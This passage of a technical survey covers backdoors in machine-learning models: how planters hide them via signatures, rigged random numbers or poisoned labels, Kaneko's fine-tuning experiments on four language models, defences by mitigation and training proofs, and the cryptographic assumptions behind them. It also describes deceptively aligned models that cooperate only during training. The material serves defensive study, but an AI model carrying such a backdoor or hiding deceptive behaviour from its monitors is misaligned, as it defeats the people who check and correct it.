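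A function is τ-heavy if each parity's weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority of three is ½-heavy.

The mitigator runs the Goldreich-Levin algorithm on the suspect model to list the parities with large weights. It then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones by averaging the product of the label and the parity over fresh labelled examples. The model therefore affects the result only through the list, which is the same for every accurate model, so a planter who shifts the weights but keeps the model accurate cannot add or remove a parity. If the mean squared errors of the suspect model and of the best τ-heavy function are both at most (τ/6)², no weight differs between the two by more than τ/3. With τ = ½, parities that belong on the list have weights of at least 1/3 in the suspect model, and all others have at most 1/6.

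For yes/no classifiers, the suspect model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)², and the clean model's error rate can be a little over four times the limit used in the guarantee. In a decision tree that asks at most ten questions, every weight is a multiple of 1/512, so the suspect model may be wrong on only one input in 38 million. To confirm such a rate with 95 per cent confidence, the bank would need more than 100 million labelled examples, all classified correctly. Better analysis could relax the limit somewhat, but with this technique the mean squared error apparently has to stay below τ², because at τ² a planter could delete a parity from the model and the search would not find it.

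The mitigator needs less computation because it can query a model that already contains the solution, which lets it run in polynomial time. If a form has 1,000 questions, there are about 10²³ ways to choose ten of them, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn functions of about log n unknown answers from random examples. This advantage disappears for small trees. With 50 questions and a depth of five, there are only about 2.4 million parities, and the bank could try them all on an ordinary computer without the delivered model.

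### Cleaning one answer at a time

A local mitigator returns a clean answer for one input x\* without building a whole model. Goldwasser and colleagues give such mitigators for models that predict a number, when the true function is close to a linear function or a polynomial. The inputs are real-valued and uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region.

With real numbers, equally spaced points on a random line may leave the region and are no longer evenly distributed over it, so the mitigator chooses the points differently. It draws a random point x from the region and extends a line from x\* through x to the boundary, at distance t from x\*. It then picks a second point on this line at distance r from x\*, with probability density n × rⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ, which makes the second point evenly distributed over the region as well. Large values of r are more likely because most of the volume of a high-dimensional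 region lies near its boundary. The mitigator queries the model at both points and extrapolates linearly from the two replies to x\*. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the results.

This extension magnifies errors. For n = 100, half of all points lie between 98.6 and 99.7 per cent of the way to the boundary. Two such points are typically about a hundredth of the line's length apart, while x\* is almost the full length away, so a small error in either reply grows about a hundredfold. Theorem 7.1 therefore requires the labels to be within δ/(20n) of a linear function, and the model to be within δ/(20n) of the correct label on at least 99 per cent of inputs. Under these conditions it guarantees, except with negligible probability, an answer within δ of the true linear function at every x\*. Suppose a model uses 100 fields to estimate how much a customer can repay. To guarantee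 every estimate to within $10,000, the delivered model must be accurate to within $5 on 99 per cent of applications, though it can be wrong by any amount on the rest.

The mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes does not grow with n. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n, which may be only a few hundred for 100 fields. The bank would need about as many just to check that the model meets the 99 per cent requirement. With a million fields, the mitigator would avoid the need for far more examples, but the error factor would be 20 million.

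A planter can still choose the answer within the margin δ. A refined version removes this freedom when the noise in the true labels is independent and not under the planter's control. The mitigator compares the model with fresh labelled examples to estimate how far the planter has pushed the answers up or down, then subtracts that estimate. The result is right on average for every x\*, although a planter can still make it more variable. Ignoring constants, errors grow by a factor of n^0.9 instead of n, which for 100 fields is 63 instead of 100.

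For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a one-variable polynomial through the replies. The method tolerates a model that is badly wrong on a fraction of inputs below 1/(20d). It can multiply the model's errors on the remaining inputs by up to about (nd²)^d, which is roughly 700 million for n = 100 and d = 3. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a factor of this general form, n raised to a multiple of d, is unavoidable in a related setting where the aim is to recover the polynomial itself. The example with a prime modulus avoids this error growth because its arithmetic is exact.

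### Where detecting and mitigating come apart

A bank with a reliable mitigator for yes/no decisions can also use it to check single applications, the task that Christiano and colleagues study. The bank compares the mitigator's clean answer with the delivered model's answer and flags the application if they differ. The backdoor is still undetectable under the 2022 definition, because until a triggered application arrives, the bank sees only the occasional disagreement that an honest model would also produce.

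Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, formalise the connection between detection and mitigation in a different setting. An honest party both trains and defends the model, and an outside attacker submits a batch of harmful inputs. A defence by detection must flag the batch whenever the model makes too many errors on it. A defence by mitigation must either flag the batch or return mostly correct answers. Neither defence may flag ordinary inputs often.

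For classification, a defender who can detect harmful batches can also mitigate them, and vice versa. A defender who can detect them returns the model's own answers together with the flag. A defender who can mitigate compares the corrected answers with the model's and flags the batch if more than a fraction 4ε of them differ, where ε is the tolerated error rate. This works because each input has only one correct answer, so two accurate classifiers must mostly agree. Gluch and Goldwasser note that the equivalence may fail if the trainer is malicious, so the result does not cover backdoors.

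The argument fails for generative models because one input may have many correct outputs. Two good models will usually write different replies to the same prompt, so a defender who flagged every difference would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task and prove that a defender can mitigate attacks on it but not detect them.

Each input in this task has a difficulty level. An input at level k carries a short proof that its maker had k different digital signatures, without revealing them. A correct output is another such input, at level k + √k or higher. Nobody can forge signatures, and each training example supplies only a limited number, so a model trained on K examples cannot get past around level K. An attacker needs very few examples to find that limit, because it can repeatedly feed the model's output back in as the next input. For K = 10,000, this takes about 200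 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the input that the model cannot handle. Half of all ordinary inputs are also encrypted, so no efficient detector can recognise the attacker's input, even with far more examples than the model had.

The mitigator keeps extra examples, their number proportional to √K, that were not used to train the model. With these it can answer the attacker's input without recognising it. The attacker's hardest input came from the model, so it lies only slightly beyond the model's limit, and the signatures in the extra examples are enough to answer it. The encryption is fully homomorphic, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the mitigator can answer encrypted inputs too.

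The proof assumes strongly unforgeable signatures, publicly verifiable zero-knowledge proofs that stay short however long the computation, and an identity-based form of fully homomorphic encryption. This encryption lets the attacker confirm that the model fails on the encrypted input. Mitigation also requires that the attacker have far fewer than K examples. Nobody would train a model for this task in practice, but the result shows that a proof that detection is impossible does not necessarily mean mitigation is impossible, even when the defence only has to deal with individual inputs.

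### What the bank has to know instead

These defences don't require trust in the trainer, but they do require other knowledge. Smoothing requires the bank to know how large a change a planter could make and that the right answers change slowly as the input changes. Random self-reduction needs no limit on the planter's change, but it requires a known distribution of inputs and true answers close to a sparse sum of parities, a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. In Gluch and Goldwasser's task, the defender must have examples hidden from the attacker.

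The bank can measure a model's accuracy, but it cannot easily confirm that loan decisions follow a low-degree polynomial. Real applicants are also not spread evenly over all possible forms. Language models are even further from the proven cases. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is meaningfully randomly self-reducible.

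## Do the results need an adversary who controls more than the training data?

Every cryptographic backdoor described so far relies on a planter who does more than tamper with training data. Some planters write the finished model, while others only rig the random numbers that training starts from. With the right contract, the bank can take away some of these powers.

### Four degrees of control

The attacker in the circuit theorem of Christiano and colleagues has the most power. It writes the backdoored function and also chooses the honest function that the defender must compare it with.

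An adversary who can only change the weights of the finished model has less power, because someone else decides what an honest model looks like. This adversary can still attach a signature check, or build cryptographic circuits into a language model by hand, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

A planter with even less control must run the agreed training program on the agreed data and can supply only the random numbers. This is enough to plant the random-feature backdoor and the statistically hidden backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues.

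Finally, a planter may control only the labels of some training examples.

Someone who writes the weights can also do what planters with less control do, by running the training program with rigged random numbers or changed labels and delivering the result. A planter who controls only the random numbers cannot change labels, because they must use the agreed data. An impossibility theorem is more worrying if it needs only a weak planter, while a defence that works against a strong planter is more reassuring.

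Most experimental attacks either poison the data or directly change the weights or training procedure. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, earlier attacks of both kinds lack a guarantee against every efficient detector. Poisoning influences the model only indirectly and can leave recognisable traces in its internal representations. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues suspected in 2022 that poisoning would probably be detectable, but they based this on known attacks and defences and did not prove it.

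### What a proof of training covers

Suppose the bank demands a cryptographic proof that the company ran an agreed training program on agreed data. A valid proof would rule out the signature check, because the program has no step that adds one. The company could still plant the random-feature backdoor, which needs only rigged random numbers.

Proofs that go by this name also differ in what they establish. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a company commits to a model without revealing its weights and proves that the model has a stated loss on test sequences that an auditor chose. A 2023 scheme proves that the company obtained the model by running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. The 2026 proof does not show how the model was trained. It is about as useful against backdoors as the bank's accuracy test, because a model with rare triggers passes both.

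Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, certify the training itself. For every update, their system records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a fingerprint of the data, in a chain of signed entries. It then repeats a random sample of the updates and compares the results with the record. With this system, training a language model with two billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long. Older methods prove every update and require far more computation.

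The experiments repeated one per cent of the updates. This works well against poisoning that affects many updates. If 500 of them are false, the chance that the sample misses them all is 0.7 per cent. But a planter needs only one false update to swap in different weights, and random repetition alone would miss it 99 per cent of the time. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter an obfuscated checking program that runs on the trainer's own machine.

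Liu and Sharma's verifier supplies the model's complete starting state. This is essential against the random-feature backdoor, because if the first layer were rigged before training began, every recorded update would still be correct and the certificate would still be valid.

### Three ways to certify the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The simplest is for the client to supply the random numbers along with the data, so that the company has nothing left to choose. A network with 1,000 features and a million input coordinates needs a billion Gaussian values, but the client could send a short random seed and name a public generator to expand it.

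Alternatively, the company could prove that it sampled the numbers correctly. The proof has to show how the company produced them, because planted numbers look like correctly sampled ones. For example, the company could show that it computed the numbers with a fixed formula from a public random value it could not influence.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes using publicly verifiable randomness for the related purpose of choosing minibatches, the small groups of examples used in each update. A trainer who chooses minibatches freely can search for ones that imitate the effect of other data. With 50,000 examples in minibatches of 100, public randomness leaves the trainer only 500 minibatches to search in each pass through the data. This makes forgery much less likely, but *zkUnlearner* does not prove that the chance of an approximate forgery is negligible.

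The last remedy is a joint coin flip by several servers, at least one of which is honest. Each server picks a random string and commits to it, as if sealing it in an envelope. The servers then open the envelopes and add the strings bit by bit, ignoring carries, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If one string is random and independent of the others, so is the result.

A dishonest server could force a new draw by refusing to open its envelope when the result is unfavorable. This would hardly help someone planting a random-feature backdoor, because with the tolerance of 0.001 used earlier, 1,000 honestly drawn vectors fit a given key with a probability of about 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰.

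Certified random numbers put the company in the same position as any outsider, who has no key and would have to search for one.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that proving correct training takes considerably more work than the training itself. They consider it a more serious drawback that the remedies apply only when the client can say which algorithm to run. A bank without experts pays the company to choose the algorithm too, and a proof would then show only that the company ran the algorithm it chose. They leave this case to future work.

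### A procedure that installs a rule also learns it

A model learns the patterns in its training data even when the training run is fully certified. Kaneko asks whether someone who controls only the labels can install a cryptographically protected backdoor.

In Kaneko's setting, a secret rule V determines which inputs are triggers, with V(x) = 1 for a trigger and 0 otherwise. The training procedure receives a sample S of inputs from a distribution D, each labelled with V(x). Nothing else in training, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers, may depend on V. The attacker may choose D based on V, for instance by including many triggers, but the backdoor must work on inputs drawn from D.

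Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the attacker's chosen response to x, and 0 otherwise. The backdoored model fails to respond to a share ε₁ of triggers and responds wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs. Lemma 1 concerns the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

which trains a model on S and checks whether x sets off its backdoor. According to the lemma, this is an efficient way to learn V, and its error rate is

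ε₁ × Pr(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ × Pr(V(x) = 0),

which is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

The proof shows that the procedure is a polynomial-time learner for V. It builds a predictor for V using no information about V except labelled examples, and both training and checking the response take polynomial time. The predictor errs on exactly the inputs where the backdoor does. For example, if half the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10 per cent of them and responds to 4 per cent of the others, the predictor's error rate is 7 per cent.

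If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, no efficient procedure can install it through labels. If a procedure can install it, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule. Kaneko assumes that everything about the training procedure except V is public.

A secret key does not change this. If the key is part of the model's prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

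The lemma does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key, because those inputs come from a different distribution than the one on which the backdoor must work. It also does not cover rigged random numbers.

### Four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with a fixed sentence. The defender fine-tuned the same base model, with the same number of labelled examples, to classify whether an input was a trigger.

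In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and marked the input as a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In the easy version, one secret position had weight 1 and all others had weight 0, so the rule depended on a single number. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

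With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Both sides improved together as the number of triggers grew. For Gemma 2, the attacker's accuracy was 52, 62, 83 and 94 per cent with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 triggers, and the defender's was 50, 59, 79 and 93 per cent.

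Neither side did better than chance on the hard rule. The attacker's models classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. Llama 3 gave the attacker's response to 30 per cent of new triggers and 30 per cent of ordinary inputs, so it did not distinguish between them.

The hard rule is an instance of learning with rounding, a lattice problem that cryptographers consider hard in high dimensions. The experiment uses sixteen dimensions, which is far too few for that argument, so Kaneko relies instead on the fact that gradient-based training is known to have difficulty learning such rules. The experiment is therefore evidence about fine-tuning and does not show that every efficient algorithm would fail.

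A second experiment used rules that require up to ten secret strings to appear in a text. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5 per cent, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. The median requirements were equal or one step apart for every number of strings, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

Three published attacks gave similar results. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the attacker's average accuracy was 86 per cent and the defender's was 84 per cent. The figures were 79 and 80 per cent for a writing style, and 90 and 88 per cent for a statistical pattern of words.

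### The defender needs examples of triggers

Kaneko assumes that the defender starts with labelled triggers from the attacker's distribution. A bank that has never seen a trigger lacks these examples, and access to the weights does not automatically provide them. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get them by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating after an incident.

In the experiment with secret strings, Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find triggers without help. The defender used an existing search method, Piccolo, to find likely triggers and took the labels from the backdoored model's own responses. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, it took about one step more data, and with ten strings most runs missed the target even with 10,000 examples. So finding triggers can be the harder part of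 the defence.

Reconstructing a backdoor rule is also different from detecting that a model has one. With the checksum backdoor of 2022, anyone who knows how the planter grouped the coordinates can read the secret string off a single trigger, so a suitable training procedure could learn the rule from labels. But a detector that can only query the model and has no triggers would almost never find the backdoor. Kaneko's result therefore does not rule out that poisoning could produce an undetectable backdoor.

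A defender who can recognise triggers may still be unable to make them. Suppose every trigger carries a valid digital signature and the matching verification key. A purpose-built training procedure could copy the key from the examples and build a signature check that uses it. A defender could do the same and block every trigger, but could not sign a new one. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to learn such a check, but the example shows that the lemma permits a non-replicable backdoor. The lemma excludes a rule that the attacker can install through labels but that a defender with enough labelled examples cannot learn to recognise.

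### A hidden flaw without a planter

A model can also have a hidden flaw that nobody planted. Bogdanov and colleagues prove this for their networks. Even when training is honest, these networks contain pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs, and no efficient algorithm can find the pairs if standard lattice problems are hard. They find this remarkable because cryptographic hardness usually takes careful design, but here it comes from an ordinary random layer. Such a flaw does little harm as long as nobody can find the inputs that expose it.

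A deceptively aligned model, which cooperates only when its inputs show signs of training, would be more dangerous because the inputs on which it stops cooperating could turn up in normal use. Christiano and colleagues draw an analogy with backdoors: the original function f is a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function f\* is the deceptive one, D is the distribution of training inputs, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

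The analogy helps because the two models, like f and f\*, behave alike on almost all training inputs. If they often differed, training would probably correct the deceptive one. Judging one input at a time also suits the problem, because a developer can monitor a model while it runs and still modify it.

The 2022 definition of undetectability fits less well because it compares the models that an honest procedure produces with those that a planter produces, and in this case the honest procedure produced the flawed model. None of the theorems described here resolves the alternative question of whether an efficient test can distinguish the cooperative models that a training procedure produces from the deceptive ones.

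Christiano and colleagues think the random trigger is the main flaw in their analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment. In their game, the attacker must insert a backdoor that works for a randomly chosen input. In deceptive alignment, the architecture and the training data determine which inputs cause trouble. The voting defence relearns the function from random samples, and it works because those samples are unlikely to reveal anything about a random trigger. If the network's normal learning process leads to deception, all the relearned copies might make the same mistake, and a majority vote would not correct it.

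Kaneko's lemma does not fill this gap. A defender could rerun the training, but would have no labelled examples of the inputs on which the model stops behaving as intended.

The attacker in the circuit theorem also hides its change with a cryptographic obfuscator. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers still struggle to work out how such networks reach their answers. There is no proof that this looser obfuscation defeats every efficient defender, so better methods of analysis might overcome it, but it could still defeat the existing ones.

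Unlike the defender in the game, developers can examine the entire training process, including the data. In the circuit theorem, the attacker's history would include the secret key, and a defender who had the key would win easily. Christiano and colleagues hope that the training history might help in a similar way, and they propose studying games in which the defender receives more of it. But the records of an ordinary training run may not contain anything like the key, which is short and solves the defender's problem.

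## How well supported are the hardness assumptions?

Most of the impossibility theorems hold only if certain computational problems are hard. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Result | Assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum backdoor, hidden from queries | None | Not applicable |
| Signature backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Some one-way function exists | Anyone who can read the code can make triggers, though a planter can still hide a backdoor from queries |
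| Random-feature backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | GapSVP or SIVP is hard for quantum computers in the worst case | A detector can find the backdoor in the weights |
| ReLU backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Sparse PCA is hard, which researchers infer from planted clique | If sparse PCA is easy, a detector can find the backdoor |
| Statistically hidden backdoor (Bogdanov and colleagues) | None for hiding; for exclusive use, number balancing and perceptron problems that are hard if worst-case lattice problems are | Outsiders may match the key, but the backdoor stays hidden |
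| Backdoor in any obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | iO and one-way functions exist | The proof of undetectability fails |
| No efficient defence for all circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | iO and one-way functions exist | The proof fails, and an efficient defence may exist |

Refuting an assumption does not always produce an attack. The reduction for sparse PCA turns a sparse PCA solver into a planted clique solver, so a fast algorithm for planted clique would remove the main evidence that sparse PCA is hard without providing a way to detect the backdoor. For lattices, researchers know reductions in both directions. They can also turn CLWE into LWE, so a good enough lattice algorithm would solve both.

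### One scheme can fail while the theorem stands

The existence of one-way functions is the safest assumption in the table, because it requires only one function that is hard to invert. Candidates come from factoring, lattices, error-correcting codes and ordinary hash functions, and an algorithm that broke one family would not automatically break the others. Leonid Levin described a specific function that yields a one-way function if any exists. It treats the start of its input as a short program and runs that program on the rest. Some random inputs start with a program that is hard to invert, and standard methods amplify this hardness. The function is far too slow to use, but with it a planter would not, in principle, need to know which candidate is secure.

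Individual signature schemes can fail. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers had used the model Mythos Preview to find an improved key-recovery attack on HAWK, a lattice-based scheme. Ed25519, which Ngo and colleagues fitted into a small picture, belongs to the EdDSA family. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), the US National Security Agency listed algorithms it wants operators to inventory, including EdDSA, after AI companies privately disclosed weaknesses in cryptography now in use. One cryptographer inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected, but the security firm Bitsight reads the list only as a checklist.

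The signature theorem would still hold after such a break, because a planter can switch to another scheme. Models already delivered, however, would still use the broken one. The verification key is in the model file, so anyone who has the file could forge signatures and use the backdoor. Someone limited to queries still could not, because forging requires the verification key and queries do not reveal it.

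Someone planting a backdoor could require two signatures from unrelated schemes, so that forging a trigger for a new application means breaking both. With Ed25519 and Dilithium2, the two signatures would total about 20,000 bits, or about four fifths of the bits in a CIFAR-10 image.

### Hard in the worst case and hard on average

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on typical inputs from a stated distribution. Hiding a backdoor requires average-case hardness, because the planter draws the key at random.

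A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on average. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that connected points always differ. This is hard in the worst case unless P equals NP, but it is easy for random networks of 50 points in which each pair is connected with probability ½. Such a network contains, on average, about 3,600 groups of four mutually connected points, and a single group rules out a colouring, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is almost never wrong.

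Lattice problems are unusual because worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. A lattice consists of all points that one can reach from the origin by adding and subtracting copies of given basis vectors. The basis vectors (7, 4) and (5, 3) look fairly long, but

3 × (7, 4) − 4 × (5, 3) = (1, 0),

so their lattice contains a vector of length 1. Finding such a vector is easy in two dimensions and appears to be very hard in a thousand. Two versions of the task matter here, both with an approximation factor γ that says how far from perfect an answer may be.

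- GapSVP, the gap version of the shortest vector problem, gives a lattice and a length r. The solver must decide whether the shortest non-zero vector has length at most r or more than γr.
- SIVP, the shortest independent vectors problem, asks for n vectors of an n-dimensional lattice that point in independent directions. The longest of them may be at most γ times as long as necessary.

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found the first reduction from problems like these, on arbitrary lattices, to a random problem. The random-feature backdoor relies on a similar reduction by Bruna and colleagues. They showed that an efficient algorithm for random CLWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice, including the hardest.

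A reduction from arbitrary lattices is stronger evidence than a conjecture about random instances alone. Such a conjecture can fail because the chosen distribution has a weakness that nobody noticed, as with the colouring problem. With the reduction, any such weakness would make the underlying problem easy on all lattices. Decades of failed attempts to solve that problem therefore also count as evidence for the security of a new construction. Boudgoust (2025) points out in *Lattice-Based Cryptography* that most lattice-based constructions have this kind of support.

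GapSVP is NP-hard when γ is close to 1, but the reductions need γ to be larger than √n. NP-hardness for factors that large would have consequences that most complexity theorists consider false. The lattice problems used here could therefore turn out to be easy even if P and NP are different. Because these problems are assumed to be hard even for quantum computers, the random-feature theorem also covers detectors that use one.

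The exclusive key of Bogdanov and colleagues also has support from lattice problems. Finding signs that nearly balance one row of a random matrix is called number balancing, and finding signs that balance several rows at once is a version of the symmetric binary perceptron problem. The reductions mentioned earlier derive the hardness of both problems from lattices, although both look like random puzzles with no worst-case guarantee.

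### The lattice results of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices with results found by an internal research version of Claude. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

The attack concerns structured lattices. Describing a generic 256-dimensional lattice takes a table of 256 × 256 numbers. A structured one may need only a single list of 256 numbers, because each further row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the number that wraps around changing sign. The post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space by using module lattices, which combine several such blocks. The new quantum algorithm exploits this structure. The most practical attacks essentially ignore it and treat the lattice as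 a generic one, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

If the number of blocks stays fixed and each block has size n, the running time is n^O(log n). This is quasi-polynomial, slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. The figures come from the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Several of the group's members saw the results before publication. The running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the number of blocks. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

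The attack does not undermine the random-feature proof, because that proof starts from arbitrary lattices and the attack works only on a special family. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. It adds that other findings in the release strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured-lattice cryptography. These findings support the assumed hardness of the general family of problems on which both white-box lattice backdoors depend, but CIRG does not discuss CLWE or the balancing problems individually.

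A planter could not have used the structured version in any case, because the rows of an honest first layer are independent, and rows that were shifted copies of each other would be immediately noticeable. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking why the designers of the standards accepted the risk of extra structure to get shorter keys. The random-feature planter does not face this choice, because a layer of Gaussian weights is easily large enough to hold unstructured vectors.

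Structure does matter for a signature backdoor that uses Dilithium2, because ML-DSA is the standardised form of Dilithium. If someone made the new attack practical, anyone with a quantum computer could forge the backdoor's triggers.

A different line of attack began a month earlier, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables has a solution takes time exponential in n, even if every clause has only three terms. In the same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses. Researchers had trusted all three hypotheses for decades.

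The new formula-solving method also applies to lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with much prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, translates structured LWE into a network of logical constraints and extends the approach to unstructured LWE. The running time is about 2^(N/√log N), ignoring constants, where N is a measure of the network's size. Even for N = 2¹⁰⁰, √log N is only 10, so the exponent is only 10 times smaller than N. The algorithm is still far from polynomial, so it does not contradict the assumptions in the table.

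### Planted clique and sparse PCA

The ReLU backdoor has no worst-case guarantee. Its support comes from planted clique, which is itself a conjecture about random instances. The problem starts with a network of n points in which each pair is connected with probability ½. The largest clique, meaning a group of points that are all connected to each other, then has about 2 log₂ n members, or roughly 40 for a million points. A larger clique can be planted by choosing k points at random and connecting them all to each other. The task is to tell the altered network from an untouched one.

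If k is well above √n, the chosen points have noticeably more connections than the others, and simple methods find them. The planted clique conjecture says that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds when k is smaller than √n by a factor of some fixed positive power of n. In 2024 Hirahara and Shimizu proved that several versions of the conjecture are equivalent, so it doesn't matter which of them a reduction assumes.

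The evidence that planted clique is hard consists mainly of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, such as methods that use only averages over the data and tests based on low-degree polynomials. Goldwasser and colleagues cite similar evidence for CLWE, in addition to the reduction from lattices. Such evidence has been misleading before. Lower bounds for low-degree polynomials and related methods had suggested that it was hard to find a hidden direction in data much like Gaussian pancakes, but with layers of zero thickness. In 2021 Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna found it with the lattice algorithm LLL. The random-feature planter must therefore leave some thickness in the layers. In 2025 Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari disproved a general conjecture that would have made the failure of low-degree polynomials evidence against all efficient algorithms. Neither result solves planted clique,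 but both weaken the usual argument that it is hard.

Even if the conjecture is true, it provides little security at practical sizes. Suppose n is a million and k is 250, which is about n^0.4 and well below √n = 1,000. An algorithm that Deshpande and Montanari published in 2013 finds cliques down to a size of about 0.6√n, which is 600 here, so it fails. But an attacker can guess three members of the clique and keep only the points connected to all three. That leaves the other 247 members and about 125,000 outsiders. The algorithm's threshold is now about 0.6 × √125,000, or 210, so it should find the remaining members.

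Three randomly chosen points all lie inside the clique about once in 65 billion attempts, and the attacker can discard seven out of eight wrong guesses immediately because the three points are not all connected to each other. The whole search would take very roughly 10²² steps, which a large data centre can do. In general, the number of points the attacker must guess grows with log n, so a quasi-polynomial-time attack always exists. As far as anyone knows, lattice problems of comparable size are much harder.

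### Obfuscation depends on an algorithm existing

iO is a different sort of assumption, because it asserts that a certain algorithm exists. It could therefore be true in a world where no problem is hard. If P equalled NP, one could replace any circuit with the first of the smallest circuits that compute the same function. Two circuits with the same behaviour would then become identical, which is perfect iO. But no one-way functions would exist, and a detector could find the planted difference between the honest and backdoored circuits. This is why the theorems of Kalavasis and colleagues and of Christiano and colleagues assume one-way functions too.

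For years, researchers proposed obfuscators based on new mathematical tools, and other researchers broke many of them. The situation improved in 2020, when Jain, Lin and Sahai built iO from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. Their version from 2022 uses three:

- certain relations between points on elliptic curves are hard to recognise, even with a map called a pairing that allows one multiplication of hidden values;
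- linear equations modulo a large prime are hard to solve when a small fraction of them are wrong;
- a pseudorandom generator can be secure even if each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

In 2024 Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan replaced the last of these with another problem about noisy equations. Bogdanov and colleagues criticise the obfuscated networks on other grounds but accept that iO probably exists under "well-founded cryptographic assumptions".

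These assumptions must hold against attackers whose running time is 2^(n^ε) for some constant ε > 0, not only against polynomial-time attackers, so they are stronger than the others in this respect. The speed-ups that followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis do not reach this limit, because N/√log N is larger than N^ε for every ε below 1 once N is large.

The elliptic-curve assumption fails against quantum computers, which can solve the underlying problem with Shor's algorithm. Proposals for iO that would withstand quantum attacks use newer assumptions, which researchers have had less time to test. If the current constructions failed, the two obfuscation theorems would still be true as conditional statements, since they work with any iO scheme, but there would be much less reason to believe their premise that iO exists.

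### Why no theorem names a safe size

All these assumptions are asymptotic, meaning they describe how difficulty grows with problem size, while a bank has one model of a fixed size. A backdoor in that model can be very easy to detect even if the assumptions are true, or practically impossible to detect even if they are false.

The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that an assumption can fail without practical consequence. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The lattice attack is similarly impractical. Leaving out constants, n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴ for the standards' block size of 256, but CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum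 operations. The standards also keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so the better growth rate in n does not directly apply to them.

With the random-feature backdoor, a planter faces the opposite danger, that the underlying lattice problems are small enough to solve. In the earlier example with a million input coordinates, the key changed 100 of them, and the proof derived the backdoor's security from lattice problems in 100 dimensions. In 2021, Ducas, Stevens and van Woerden found a nearly shortest vector in a random 180-dimensional lattice in less than two months, on one machine with four graphics cards. The proof therefore gives no assurance that the backdoor in this example is secure.

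The backdoor might still be hard to find at this size, because the detector does not know which 100 coordinates to examine and the proof does not count the work of finding them. A planter who wanted better protection could spread the key over 1,000 coordinates, but this would increase the key's length from 20 to about 63 and make the change to each application easier to notice.

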